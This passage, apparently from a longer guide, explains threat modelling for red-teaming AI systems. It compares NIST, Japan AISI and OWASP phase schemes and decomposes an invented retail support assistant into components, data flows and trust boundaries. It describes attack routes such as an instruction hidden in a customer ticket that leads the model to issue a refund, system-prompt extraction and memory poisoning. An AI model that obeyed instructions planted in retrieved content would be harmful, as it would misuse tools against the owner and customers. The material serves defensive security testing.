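# Threat modelling in AI red-teaming engagements: from system decomposition to test plan

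## What a security engagement on an AI system is and how it is divided into phases

Threat modelling is the practice of working out on paper how a system could be harmed, or cause harm, before anyone attacks it. Software engineers have practised it for more than two decades. Teams that test AI products now use it too, mostly to decide which attacks to spend time on. A team may have only a few weeks, and a language model accepts any text as input, so the team cannot try every attack. Microsoft's red team reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that fully manual testing had become impractical. The number of products waiting for a test kept growing, while models had gained new abilities, images and audio had created new ways to attack them, and products increasingly gave them tools and higher privileges. Automation helps with the volume, but someone still has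 to decide what an attacker would be trying to achieve against each product.

An engagement is a security exercise on a named system, with an agreed scope, period, team and report. The red team examines and attacks the system on its owner's behalf. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) defines the role a little more widely, as checking from an attacker's viewpoint how well an organisation's countermeasures and "response structure" work. An engagement under this definition therefore tests the people who should notice and respond to an attack as well as the software. The Institute also counts fairness, privacy and transparency as parts of AI safety, so an engagement may test whether the system gives discriminatory answers as well as whether an attacker can steal records.

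An asset is something the owner wants protected, such as customer records, money or a service. A threat is a way an actor or a fault could harm an asset through a particular part of the system. The harm need not be immediate. The Institute points out that some weaknesses, such as those that expose a system's internal workings, do no direct damage but help an attacker do something worse.

A threat model is the record of assets, actors, threats and assumptions for one system. Recording the threats lets other people review them and find out later why the team left any untested. The threat model is one of several artefacts (documents or datasets that one phase produces and a later phase uses) in an engagement.

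The support assistant is an invented system that an online retailer runs on its website. When a customer types a question, an input filter screens the message, and the application then searches a store of help articles and past tickets for relevant passages. The application sends those passages to a language model, along with the retailer's own instructions and the customer's message. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Another company runs the model and sells access to it through an application programming interface (API). The model can output a reply or a request for the application to use one of two tools, one that reads customer records and one that issues refunds. An output filter checks the reply before the customer sees it. The retailer wants to protect the records, its money and the service.

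### Threat modelling, penetration testing, red teaming and benchmarks

These activities share tools and often staff, and vendors and buyers use their names interchangeably. It is easier to distinguish them by the question each is used to answer.

During threat modelling, the team works out what could go wrong with the system and through which part of it, without attacking anything. For the support assistant, the team might write down that a customer could put an instruction into a ticket, that the application could retrieve that ticket months later, and that the model could then issue a refund the retailer did not owe. The team won't know whether this would really happen until someone tests it.

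A penetration tester tries to exploit weaknesses in the software or network as it stands, to find out whether an attacker could. On the support assistant, that might mean bypassing the language model and calling the refund service directly with a forged customer number. In *AI security testing*, part of its online AI Exchange, the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) recommends this kind of test for systems with tools. It reasons that a rule that exists only in the model's instructions does not constrain an attacker who can get his own instructions to the model.

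Red teaming starts from an adversary's goal. For example, a red team might test whether someone can get an undeserved refund from a retailer, by any route and over any number of conversations, and whether the retailer would notice. The team may use penetration testing, or it may get the refund through conversation alone.

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with a scoring rule, used to compare one model with another or with its own previous version. If the model behind the support assistant refuses 99 of every 100 harmful requests in a public benchmark, the retailer learns almost nothing about refunds, because the benchmark contains none of the retailer's tools, tickets or filters. Microsoft also distinguishes attacks on end-to-end systems from safety benchmarks that measure the model alone. The Japan AI Safety Institute says that standard evaluation tools are not enough to confirm that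 a system's countermeasures are adequate.

In its AI Exchange, OWASP divides testing slightly differently, into three strategies: conventional security testing, by which it means penetration testing; model performance validation; and AI security testing, which it treats as the part of red teaming that simulates attacks on the model. Performance validation compares the model's outputs with the intended ones on a test set, much as quality control would. It is also useful for security, because a change in the results can show that somebody has tampered with the training data or the model.

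The confusion of names affects buyers most. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) reports that many cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or will only run a packaged set of jailbreak prompts, which are inputs written to make a model break its safety rules. OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor include a warning about stock jailbreak libraries presented as original work. OWASP also separates "simple" systems, such as customer chatbots and RAG applications, from systems that act through tools. The support assistant belongs in the second group because it has a refund tool, although a customer would take it for a simple chatbot. A vendor who examined only its replies would miss the tool that pays out money.

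### Three properties of AI systems that alter the work

A language model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply with it on the next, so a single failed attempt is weak evidence that an attack does not work. If an attack succeeds on one attempt in twenty and the attempts are independent, twenty attempts in a row will still all fail about 36% of the time (0.95^20). OWASP therefore tells testers to run each test several times and report how often they could reproduce a finding, rather than a pass or fail. It adds that testers should not dismiss a rare outcome with severe consequences just because they observed it infrequently.

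Long conversations add to the difficulty. OWASP warns that a model's resistance to a single message does not predict its resistance over a whole session. A constraint that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth. The threat model for the support assistant therefore needs to record how many turns the attacker has for each threat, which a threat model for an ordinary web form would not need to do.

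A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. For the support assistant, that stream contains the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the retrieved tickets. A well-written database program, by contrast, sends the query and the user's data separately, so a database command entered as a surname does no harm. Developers can mark which part of the text is which, and model makers train their models to give the developer's part more weight, but this training only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong text. Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. Someone places text in material the model reads, such as a document, and the model follows it as an instruction. OWASP notes that the attacker is typically not the person using the system at the time. The list of actors for the support assistant therefore includes anyone who has ever filed a ticket,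 whether or not they open the chat window again.

The importance of prompt injection is less settled than its fame suggests. OWASP ranked it first in the August 2026 edition of its Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models, for the third year running. That rank rests largely on professional judgement. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), OWASP concedes that prompt injection would not have made the list if risks were ranked by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that few clean cases appear in public databases because teams work hard to prevent the attack. That may be right, but there would also be few recorded cases if the attack were rarer than practitioners believe.

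Whatever the rank, OWASP advises designers to assume that somebody will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model may do and where its outputs may go. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* (2026) reports that, in the same list, OWASP also advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover hidden instructions, and not to rely on those instructions as the only control over who may do what. If the support assistant's refund limit exists only as a sentence in its prompt, a threat modeller should treat the limit as absent.

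Key components also often belong to someone else. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes the use of outside models as common, and one configuration it covers is a model that another organisation runs and offers over an API. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2026 list counts third-party models, training data and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour) as part of the supply chain, along with ordinary software packages. The retailer cannot inspect the weights of the model it rents and probably does not know what data went into it. The provider may also replace the model after the red team writes its threat model but before testing begins.

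A red team can deal with part of this by recording which model version it expects, which filters it believes the provider applies and which events it thinks the provider logs. OWASP asks that tests use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as the live service, and the team can check its recorded assumptions against that service on the day of the test. The team may also need the provider's authorisation.

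### From four questions to a sequence of phases

The order of the preparatory work comes from four questions that Adam Shostack, a security engineer who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft, set out in his book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security* (2014). Their current wording is "What are we working on?", "What can go wrong?", "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good job?"

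Each phase depends on the one before it. The team cannot identify what might go wrong with the refund tool until it knows that the tool exists, what data reaches it and where that data comes from. The work therefore begins with decomposition, in which the team describes the system's components, the data that flows between them and the boundaries that data crosses, usually in a data flow diagram. The team then identifies threats, often with the help of a published catalogue. Shostack wrote for people who build software, who normally respond to a threat by changing the design. A red team does not own the system, so it responds first with a test plan. The fixes come after the tests have shown which threats are real and the owner has decided what to spend on fixing them.

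The quality of the work needs checking at every stage. The team can ask whether the diagram matches the running system, whether each part of the diagram has threats listed against it, and whether each serious threat has a test or a recorded reason for having none. Many of these checks happen when somebody approves one artefact so that work on the next can begin.

### How four published schemes divide the work

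Published schemes for security testing divide the work into phases differently. The oldest of the four compared here is the *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2008. NIST wrote it for networks and conventional software, and it is mainly of historical interest here, because many later schemes have a similar outline.

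The newest is OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026). On 1 July 2026 the security vendor NeuralTrust (2026), which had contributed to it, announced that the draft was open for public comment. OWASP's release page, dated 20 October 2026, offers version 1.0 for download and mentions no comment period, so the period has very probably ended. NeuralTrust describes the phases more fully than OWASP's page does, but its description is of the July draft, and details may have changed by October.

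| Scheme | Phases or steps | Decomposition | Threat identification | Test planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-115 (2008), penetration testing | 1 planning; 2 discovery; 3 attack; 4 reporting | Phase 2, as a scan of hosts and services | Phase 2, as a comparison with databases of known vulnerabilities | Phase 1 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute, guide v1.10 (2025) | Process 1, planning and preparation (steps 1–5); Process 2, planning and conducting attacks (steps 6–10); Process 3, reporting and improvement plans (steps 11–15) | Step 3, then step 6-1 | Steps 6-2 and 6-3 | Step 7, continued in step 8-2 |
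| OWASP, AI Exchange | 1 define objectives and scope; 2 understand the AI system; 3 identify potential threats; 4 develop attack scenarios; 5 test execution; 6 risk assessment; 7 prioritisation and risk mitigation; 8 validation of fixes | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
| OWASP, Manual v1.0 (2026) | 1 planning; 2 reconnaissance; 3 attack surface mapping; 4 exploitation; 5 persistence; 6 impact assessment; 7 reporting; 8 remediation | Phases 2 and 3 | Phase 3 | Phase 3, within limits set in phase 1 |

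In NIST's scheme, testers agree on their rules and goals before they look at the system. This order works because they can identify threats largely by looking them up. A scanner identifies a server's version, a database lists that version's known flaws, and the tester tries them. If an attack opens up a new part of the network, the tester returns to discovery. No database lists the sentences that will make a particular retailer's assistant issue a refund, so a team testing an AI system has to work out the threats from the system's design.

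The Japan AI Safety Institute gives this much more space. Process 1 covers the decision to launch, the budget, contracts and planning, and ends with a prepared test environment and an agreed chain of escalation for emergencies. In Process 2, the team first develops risk scenarios, each of which describes a threat, its location in the system and the damage that would follow. To write them, the team studies the system's configuration and decides which information assets need protection. It then turns the risk scenarios into attack scenarios, which are plans for carrying them out that specify the environment, the access point and the combination of techniques. After the attacks, the team keeps records and closes the exercise. Process 3 covers the analysis of results, stakeholder review, a final report, improvements and a follow-up.

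This scheme is awkward in two ways. The team sets the scope in step 3 but develops its risk scenarios only in step 6, so the most worrying scenario may involve a component that nobody agreed to test. The test plan is also unfinished when the attacks begin, because the team tries individual prompts in step 8-1 before it develops the attack signatures and procedures in step 8-2 and attacks the whole system in step 8-3. That order seems sensible for a target whose reactions nobody can predict from its documentation.

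The steps in OWASP's AI Exchange match decomposition, threat identification and test planning almost one for one, but risk assessment is oddly placed sixth, after the tests. A team that followed this order literally would run every test it had thought of and only then decide what mattered. OWASP's detailed procedure for prompt injection is less strict. Testers first set aside the attacks whose risk the owner would accept anyway, and keep them in case the owner's appetite for risk changes. For systems with tools, OWASP also says that the team should build a threat model covering every external source of input before testing. The team should also confirm beforehand that the controls work under normal conditions, because otherwise it cannot distinguish a control that broke under attack from one that never worked. Finally, it should set a minimum level of coverage and report whatever it leaves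 untested as a finding in its own right.

The Manual, by contrast, puts nearly everything that precedes an attack into a single phase. Phase 1 sets objectives, skills and rules of engagement, the written agreement on what the team may touch, when and how, and when it must stop. In phase 2, the testers gather intelligence, for example by inferring which family of models the system runs on from how it refuses unsafe requests. In phase 3, as NeuralTrust describes it, they map every point at which someone can reach or influence the system. They add the data flows, guardrails and trust boundaries, which are lines where data or control passes between parties or components with different privileges. They then apply known threat taxonomies to the map to produce a concrete test plan. The reconnaissance in phase 2 suits a team that gets no documents from the system's owner. If the owner does provide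 an architecture description, the team can take the model's name from it after checking that it is up to date.

If phase 3 produces the map, the list of threats and the test plan together, there is no natural point for somebody other than the testers to check the map before the threats depend on it. An error in the map, such as a forgotten feed that copies customers' emails into the ticket store, then carries over into the plan. It is therefore safer to treat decomposition, threat identification and test planning as three phases, each with its own artefact, whichever scheme the contract names. All four schemes are recommendations by standards bodies and practitioners, not the results of a trial. Two of them come from the same foundation, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

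### Phases in time and layers of the system

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), published 21 months before the Manual, uses the word "phase" differently. Its blueprint has four phases: model, implementation, system and runtime. These are layers of the product under test, whereas the Manual divides the engagement by time. Model evaluation tests the model by itself, and implementation testing covers what developers put around it, such as filters and retrieval. At the system layer, which OWASP's summary of the guide calls infrastructure assessment, testers look for exploitable components in the deployed system, as the newsletter Resilient Cyber explains. At runtime, they look for failures in business processes and in the way several AI components interact in production.

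Threat modelling is separate from these layers. When announcing the guide, OWASP (2025) suggested that readers start with threat modelling and then move to the blueprint. A team can therefore carry out decomposition, threat identification and test planning for the implementation layer alone, if the owner has bought only that, or for all four layers together. If a contract promises "phase 2", the owner may want to ask which document the vendor is using, because the term means tests of the implementation in the 2025 guide and reconnaissance in the Manual.

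Layers are useful for checking coverage, and OWASP has kept refining them. Its AI Exchange divides penetration tests of systems with tools into four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and communication between agents. For RAG systems it uses five, which follow a document through ingestion, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and output. On the support assistant, the threat of an instruction hidden in an old ticket involves most of these layers. The ticket has to get into the store, the search has to find it, the application has to paste it into the prompt, the model has to follow the instruction and the refund tool has to accept the call. OWASP recommends testing the whole chain by planting text in a document that the system may retrieve and checking whether that text can lead to a tool call. If the retailer's red team organised its plan purely by layer, it would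 need to include at least one such test, from the ticket to the refund.

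## Decomposing the system into components, data flows and trust boundaries

During decomposition, the team describes the system in enough detail that someone who runs it could point out a mistake in the description. The data flow diagram, which software analysts have used since the 1970s, has four elements. Outside parties are people and systems that exchange data with the system but are not part of it. Processes act on data, data stores keep it, and data flows are the arrows between the other elements. Threat modellers add trust boundaries, usually as dashed lines across the arrows.

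*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) is a case study that uses a system diagram to find threats to a healthcare system built on a language model. The researchers listed the processes, data flows, data stores and outside parties, and defined eight zones, including the user, the healthcare platform, the orchestrator (the program that decides what runs next), model management and data logging. They treated every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumed that flows inside a zone were secure because the components there trust one another. This rule keeps the list of threats short, but it can miss attacks when a flow inside a zone carries text written by an outsider, as routinely happens in systems that retrieve documents.

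### From components to assumptions

Decomposition starts with a list of components. For systems with tools, OWASP tells testers to enumerate agents, orchestrators, tools and data sources. Testers more easily forget filters, log stores, the file that holds the model's instructions and the forms through which data enters. NVIDIA's introduction to its AI red team also includes the systems used to build a model, such as the training data store. The retailer behind the support assistant rents its model, so it has few of these systems. But its list should include the instruction file, because anyone who can edit that file can change how the assistant behaves.

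The team then traces every input to the model back to the person or organisation that wrote it, and every output forward to its effect. A trace that ends at "ticket store" is unfinished, because it doesn't identify who wrote the tickets. If one arrow carries text from two authors with different standing, such as staff and customers, it helps to record both.

Next to each component, the team writes down the account it runs under and everything that account may read, change or spend. The account's full permissions matter more than the component's normal use of them, because an attacker will not keep to normal use. The team can then draw the trust boundaries where privileges or control change.

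Next, the team identifies assets. The Japan AI Safety Institute has teams do this component by component, picking out critical information such as personal data or the know-how in a knowledge base. The retailer's money and the availability of its service are also assets, although neither is information. Finally, the team lists its assumptions, meaning everything in the description that it believes but has not checked. In practice, the team will go back and forth between these steps, because marking privileges tends to turn up components nobody had mentioned.

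### What the Japan AI Safety Institute tells teams to collect

The Institute's guide has the most detailed published checklist for this work of the schemes compared above. It begins with system and network diagrams, and its annex adds the use cases, an overview of how the owner operates the system, and the data the system handles. The purpose is to find out whether someone who manipulates the model's output could then attack the rest of the system.

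The harm that a model's output can cause depends first on how the system uses it. If a person only reads the output, as with a summary or translation, the harm comes from its content, which may be unfair, inappropriate or reveal somebody's details. If the model writes database queries, an attacker may get it to write one that the database should never receive. If the system executes commands or program code from the model, an attacker may be able to do almost anything the system can do. The support assistant falls between these cases because the application acts on the model's requests for refunds but does not run arbitrary code from it.

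The team also asks what the model reads. The Institute considers it unlikely that an attacker could reach a system's resources through a model with no access to databases or the internet. An internal database gives an attacker somewhere to hide malicious content. If the model has internet access, an attacker can plant text on a web page or redirect the system to a site they control. The support assistant reads only an internal store, but customers write much of its content, so an attacker may be able to plant text there too.

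Attackers can also exploit training and updates. A model trained on public datasets may have learned from poisoned data. If the system keeps learning from its users' messages, an attacker can poison it by using it. The checklist therefore includes the sources of training data, any fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and whether user data goes into training. The Institute's main guide lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of answers, as a defence, but the annex calls it reinforcement learning with *user* feedback on inputs and outputs. Ratings from paid reviewers before release can make a model safer, but if the public can rate answers after release, attackers can submit ratings too. A team should ask the owner which kind of feedback it means.

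The team records what each plug-in and library does, which components it connects to, its version and its permissions. The team uses the version to check whether a known flaw applies. The permissions limit how much damage an attacker can do through the plug-in, and the Institute warns that excessive privileges make a system highly vulnerable to manipulation. If the source code is available, the team can also check it for hidden malicious code.

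The Institute lists existing defences that an attack may have to get past: input and output filters, models that inspect messages, databases that help detect attack prompts, separation of the system prompt from the user's text, and canary tokens, which are markers that the application plants and later looks for to tell normal output from abnormal output. The team needs to know where each defence sits as well as what it does, because a filter on the chat window has no effect on text that arrives by email.

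The checklist also covers the system prompt, user prompts, API settings, the deployment environment and other organisations' red-teaming results. The team can read the system prompt to see which of the owner's rules exist only as text. An attacker who obtains the prompt can also use it to write better injections. The rate limit in the API settings determines how many attempts an attacker can make in an hour, which matters a great deal if an attack works only one time in twenty.

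Lastly, the team records whether each component is commercial, open-source or in-house. For models, the Institute distinguishes five arrangements: the organisation's own model, another organisation's model with fine-tuning, an open-source model used as it is, an open-source model with fine-tuning, and a model reached through an external API. An API adds a communication channel that could be attacked. If the model is open-source, an attacker can download the same weights and rehearse in private. Fine-tuning adds the organisation's own training data and, according to the Institute, calls for customised tests. Origin also limits what the team can test. A system may contain several models, for example one that writes search queries, one that writes answers and one that inspects them, and the team should classify each separately.

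A software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the packages in a product and their versions, can speed up this part. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers models and datasets. The Institute recommends using either if the owner has one, and OWASP's *Identifying and tackling the risks of Gen AI systems and applications* lists an AIBOM initiative for standards and tools in supply chain security. A bill of materials will not replace the diagram, because it might list every library inside the refund tool without showing that the tool can refund any order in the shop.

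### Four cases in which the boundary is hard to place

The retailer owns the ticket store, runs its server and controls which programs can write to it, so by the usual test the store is inside the trust boundary. But customers write the text of the tickets. *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents that keep records, assumes only that a search returns entries that really are in the store. That is a reasonable assumption about the software, but it does not cover the intentions of the person who wrote an entry. The team therefore needs to know both who can alter a store and who wrote its contents.

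*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an experiment on agents that disclose data through tool calls, makes this separation inside the prompt. It labels the task, the authorisation policy, the profile data and the tool's format as trusted, and a memo placed beside the task as untrusted. If the retailer's team did the same, it would label a help article as trusted and a ticket as untrusted, even though the same search returns both.

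Memory raises the same problem, and its contents can also outlast a session. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of ways to protect agents with secure hardware, lists four tiers of memory: the current context, long-term stores that the agent searches, records of past interactions, and what the model's weights hold from training. These tiers have different authors and lifespans, so a single box labelled "memory" is too coarse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an injection affects one session in a system without memory but persists in a system with it. It calls for recording the origin and scope of every memory object and making each object open to inspection.

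Some developers separate memory by role, with the system's policies in a protected channel and the user's history in another. *From Storage to Steering* (2026) describes how an attacker can get around this without planting a tool or breaking through a privilege boundary. He writes text into the user channel, which he is allowed to do, and the agent later retrieves it while deciding which tool to use. The support assistant has no feature called memory, but the team should list its ticket store as memory because what a customer wrote last year can affect an answer today.

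Tools often have more rights than the people they act for. The retailer's record tool can read every customer's record, while a logged-in customer should see only her own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* places a trust boundary at the tool call, which is right here even though the retailer owns the programs on both sides. The team then has to find out where each value in the call comes from. If the application takes the customer number from the login session, the customer can't change it through the conversation. If the model supplies the number, only the model's behaviour protects the other customers. *The Claws in Plain Sight* notes that a tool can accept a value that nobody has authorised, so the tool accepting a number doesn't prove that the number was authorised.

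Tools that may be harmless separately can also create a risk together. For example, an agent that can both read files and send email can send the files to an outsider. The support assistant can do this without an email tool, because it can put a stranger's address into its reply.

Labelling a boundary "trusted" is of little use unless the team also records which asset it had in mind. *ToolMinimize* (2026), which is about privacy in tool calls, treats the boundary between user and agent as trusted because the user chose to use the agent. It treats the boundary between agent and tool as only semi-trusted because another organisation with its own data policies may run the tool. These labels make sense when the asset is the user's privacy. The retailer could not copy them to protect its money, because the user is then one of the likelier attackers.

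The last case is a second model that works as a filter. The diagram should show it as a process with its own supplier, inputs and privileges, rather than as a mark on an arrow, because the filter also reads the attacker's text and a sufficiently general model may follow instructions in that text. The team should record which kinds of data the filter can examine. The Institute warns that a text filter may miss a forbidden term inside an image that the main model can read. The team should also ask what the application does when the filter is slow or fails, because some applications will let the message through.

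### Recent proposals for drawing these systems

A classic data-flow diagram suits software whose programmers fixed the flows in advance. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that agents can choose their workflow and actions at run time, depending on the task and what they read. A diagram of typical behaviour will therefore leave out flows an attacker could cause. The team should draw every call the application would permit, including those nobody has seen it make.

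Several recent papers on the point where instructions and data merge put the trust boundary in different places. *Silent Egress* (2026) puts it at the context composer, the part of the application that joins system prompts, user instructions and outside content into one flat text. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) puts it between privileged and untrusted messages within that text, and calls a model's ability to maintain that separation "instruction hierarchy enforcement". *The Claws in Plain Sight* labels the parts similarly but does not treat the model as a trusted means of enforcing the labels. For a threat model, the composer is the better place for the boundary because it is ordinary software that the team can inspect, and it is the last point at which the application has reliable information about who wrote what. Until the team has tested whether the model keeps the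 parts separate afterwards, that separation belongs on the list of assumptions.

Other proposals add the loop in which agents work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents with tools, describes a cycle of planning, choosing a tool, running it and updating the state, which repeats until the agent reaches its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) formalises the loop using sets of agents, tools and responses, with a round ending when the agents make no new calls. In both, the result of one tool call becomes input to the next decision, so the team should label the arrow back from a tool with the author of its content, as it does for the arrow from the user. The team should also record what stops the loop. *ToolMinimize* reports that a single request may trigger 5 to 20 tool calls.

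*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, defines a boundary as a place where a class of untrusted data meets a class of privileged operation. It assigns each boundary a yes-or-no question. Where the software builds a prompt, the question is whether the text is safe to place among trusted instructions. Where the software acts on a file or another resource, it is whether the action stays within its limits. These questions are more useful to a tester than a dashed line on a diagram, because each one can become a test. *MemLineage* takes a simpler approach and marks a subset of sensitive tools that nobody should be able to trigger without authorisation. Its examples include financial transfers, so the refund tool would qualify.

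*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) divides a deployment into a client interface, preprocessing, the model, state management and the agent framework. The researchers use these stages to locate where a failure takes effect, without blaming a particular supplier. Preprocessing, where software converts an image or a recording into something the model can read, is easy to leave out of a diagram. The researchers' benchmarks used only text and no tools, so they provide no evidence about the agent framework.

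*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* also suggests two possible columns for an inventory. One grades the outside data an agent reads as none, predefined or arbitrary, and the other grades the agent's access to sensitive data on the same scale. The grading can be hard. For example, the support assistant's ticket store is a fixed, predefined source, but anyone can file a ticket and write anything in it, so "arbitrary" is the more cautious choice.

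NVIDIA treats the phases of model development before deployment as natural security boundaries and suggests different privileges for each. In one of its examples, an organisation might allow pickle files, a model format that can carry executable code, in development and block them everywhere else. This applies even to the retailer if its input filter is an open-source model downloaded as a file.

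Most of these additions fit on an ordinary diagram. The team can draw prompt assembly as a separate process, label each flow with its author and mark the sensitive tools. The models in the papers are designed for the papers' own experiments and tools, and a retailer with one assistant probably doesn't need the formal notation.

### Working without documentation

When the owner has no current diagram, or wants to know what an outsider could find out, the team relies on the reconnaissance phase of OWASP's 2026 Manual. According to NeuralTrust, this phase covers the system's design, behaviour and defences. What the testers learn goes into the surface map of the next phase.

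Much of the early effort goes into identifying the model. According to the security vendor Lasso Security, the model family alone suggests how capable the model is, how it tends to refuse, who supplies it and which published attacks may apply. Knowing the exact version allows more targeted attacks. Testers may also be able to extract the system prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* used a capture-the-flag game, in which the tester tries to extract a hidden secret from the model, and eight in ten models leaked it. However, extracting a planted secret is not the same as recovering a whole commercial prompt, and a model may make up a plausible prompt when asked for its own.

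Testing can also reveal data flows. With permission to test on the live service, the retailer's team could file a ticket containing a harmless invented phrase, wait, and then ask the assistant about the same subject. If the answer contains the phrase, text from tickets reaches the model. A missing phrase is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the search may have returned a different document, or the job that copies tickets to the store may run only once a month.

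Findings of this kind need a label, or they'll look like facts by the time someone uses them to write threats. One workable convention gives every row in the inventory and the flow table one of four marks:

- *documented*, if the owner's papers or staff state it;
- *observed*, if the team saw it happen;
- *inferred*, if it is the best explanation of what the team saw;
- *assumed*, if the team has no direct evidence.

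An inferred row should also include the evidence, another possible explanation and a way to find out which is right. For example, the team might infer the model family from the wording of refusals, but those refusals may have come from a filter that blocked the requests before they reached the model. The owner could settle this with an invoice from the model's provider. Documented rows need a date, since a diagram from last year may no longer match the system. Where a document and a recent observation disagree, the team should ask the owner before relying on either.

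### The support assistant on paper

The retailer has provided documents, and the team has checked some of them in a test copy of the service. The team draws six zones: the public, the retailer's staff, the application, the back office (which holds customer records and handles refunds), the model provider and the payment company. This is the inventory:

| Component | Element | Origin | Privileges or contents |
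|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Outside party | – | Sends chat messages and tickets |
| Support staff | Outside party | – | Write help articles and answer tickets |
| Ticketing system | Process | Commercial, on the retailer's servers | Copies closed tickets to the store |
| Input filter | Process | Open-source model | May block a chat message |
| Chat application | Process | In-house | Assembles prompts; holds the keys to the model API and both tools |
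| Instruction file | Data store | In-house | Holds the system prompt; developers can edit it |
| Article and ticket store | Data store | Open-source | Holds help articles and past tickets |
| Language model | Process | Commercial, through an API | May request either tool; holds no keys |
| Record tool | Process | In-house | May read every customer's record |
| Customer database | Data store | Commercial | Holds names, addresses, orders and delivery notes |
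| Refund tool | Process | In-house | May refund any order |
| Payment company | Outside party | Commercial | Moves the money |
| Output filter | Process | In-house rules | May block a reply |
| Log store | Data store | Open-source | Holds prompts, replies and tool requests |

In the flow table, the "author" is whoever can determine the content, which may not be the component that sends it.

| No. | From → to | Content | Author | Boundary crossed | Status |
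|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer → input filter | Chat message | Customer | Public to application | Observed |
| 2 | Input filter → chat application | Message that passed | Customer | None | Documented |
| 3 | Customer → ticketing system | Ticket, by web form or email | Anyone | Public to application | Observed |
| 4 | Ticketing system → article and ticket store | Nightly copy of closed tickets | Customers, staff | None | Documented |
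| 5 | Support staff → article and ticket store | Help articles | Staff | Staff to application | Documented |
| 6 | Chat application → article and ticket store | Search query | Customer | None | Documented |
| 7 | Article and ticket store → chat application | Retrieved passages | Staff, past customers | None | Observed |
| 8 | Instruction file → chat application | Retailer's instructions | Developers | None | Documented |
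| 9 | Chat application → language model | Flows 2, 7 and 8, earlier turns and tool results, as one prompt | All of the above | Application to model provider | Documented |
| 10 | Language model → chat application | Reply or tool request | Model, under the influence of any author in flow 9 | Model provider to application | Observed |
| 11 | Chat application → record tool | Customer number | Login session | Application to back office | Assumed |
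| 12 | Record tool → customer database | Query for that number | Login session | None | Assumed |
| 13 | Customer database → record tool | Record, with delivery notes | Staff, customer | None | Documented |
| 14 | Record tool → chat application | The same record | Staff, customer | Back office to application | Observed |
| 15 | Chat application → refund tool | Order number and amount | Model | Application to back office | Documented |
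| 16 | Refund tool → payment company | Payment instruction | Model, through flow 15 | Back office to payment company | Documented |
| 17 | Refund tool → chat application | Confirmation | Refund tool | Back office to application | Observed |
| 18 | Chat application → output filter | Draft reply | Model | None | Documented |
| 19 | Output filter → customer | Reply | Model | Application to public | Observed |
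| 20 | Chat application → log store | Prompts, replies, tool requests | All of the above | None | Documented |

The team can now use the flow numbers to trace how a malicious ticket could lead to a refund. The ticket arrives in flow 3 and enters the store with the nightly copy (4). A later search retrieves it (7), and it goes into the prompt (9). If the model follows the instruction in the ticket, its request (10) passes through the application to the refund tool (15) and on to the payment company (16). The table also shows that neither filter would check the ticket, because the input filter examines only flow 1 and the output filter only flow 18.

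Flows 4 and 7 cross no boundary, so a team that applied the healthcare study's rule would have assumed that both were secure. The author column shows the risk in both, as well as a second route that nobody had asked about. Customers type their own delivery notes, which reach the model through flows 13, 14 and 9.

### The artefacts

By the end of the phase, the team has a diagram, an inventory, a flow table, an asset list and an assumption list. Everything in the diagram is also in the tables, but the diagram is much easier to correct in a meeting. Each arrow is labelled with its number from the flow table, and dotted arrows mark flows the team has inferred or assumed.

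The asset list for the support assistant links each asset to the places where someone could harm it. Customer records are at risk in the database, the prompt, the reply and the log, which holds a copy of all the model's input. The retailer's money is at risk at the refund tool. The service depends on the chat application and the model provider. The system prompt is a minor asset unless it contains a password.

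Each entry in the assumption list should include the consequence of being wrong:

| Assumption | If it is false |
|---|---|
| The application takes the customer number from the login session (flows 11 and 12) | A customer might talk the model into fetching someone else's record |
| The provider does not train its model on the retailer's traffic | Records could end up in the weights, and customers could influence later versions |
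| The provider deletes prompts within the period in the contract | Customer records exist in a store that is missing from the diagram |
| The nightly copy leaves out attachments | Images and documents from customers may also reach the model |
| The application blocks a message if the input filter fails | An attacker who can overload the filter can get past it |

The retailer's engineers could check the first of these in the source code within about an hour. The team must rely on the provider's word for the second and third, and may have to treat them as assumptions throughout the engagement.

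## Methods for identifying threats

The flow table lists what moves through a system and who wrote it. A team can then find threats by working through the diagram element by element, comparing the system with catalogues of known attacks, examining the system one layer at a time, or starting from a harm and working backwards. The examples below all use the support assistant's path from a customer's ticket (flow 3), through the ticket store and the prompt, to the refund tool (15) and the payment company (16).

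### Working through the diagram

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. Mauri and Damiani (2022), in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, credit it to Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg, and *Cyber Risk Propagation and Optimal Selection of Cybersecurity Controls* dates it to Microsoft in 1999. Each kind of threat violates a property that the owner wants the system to have.

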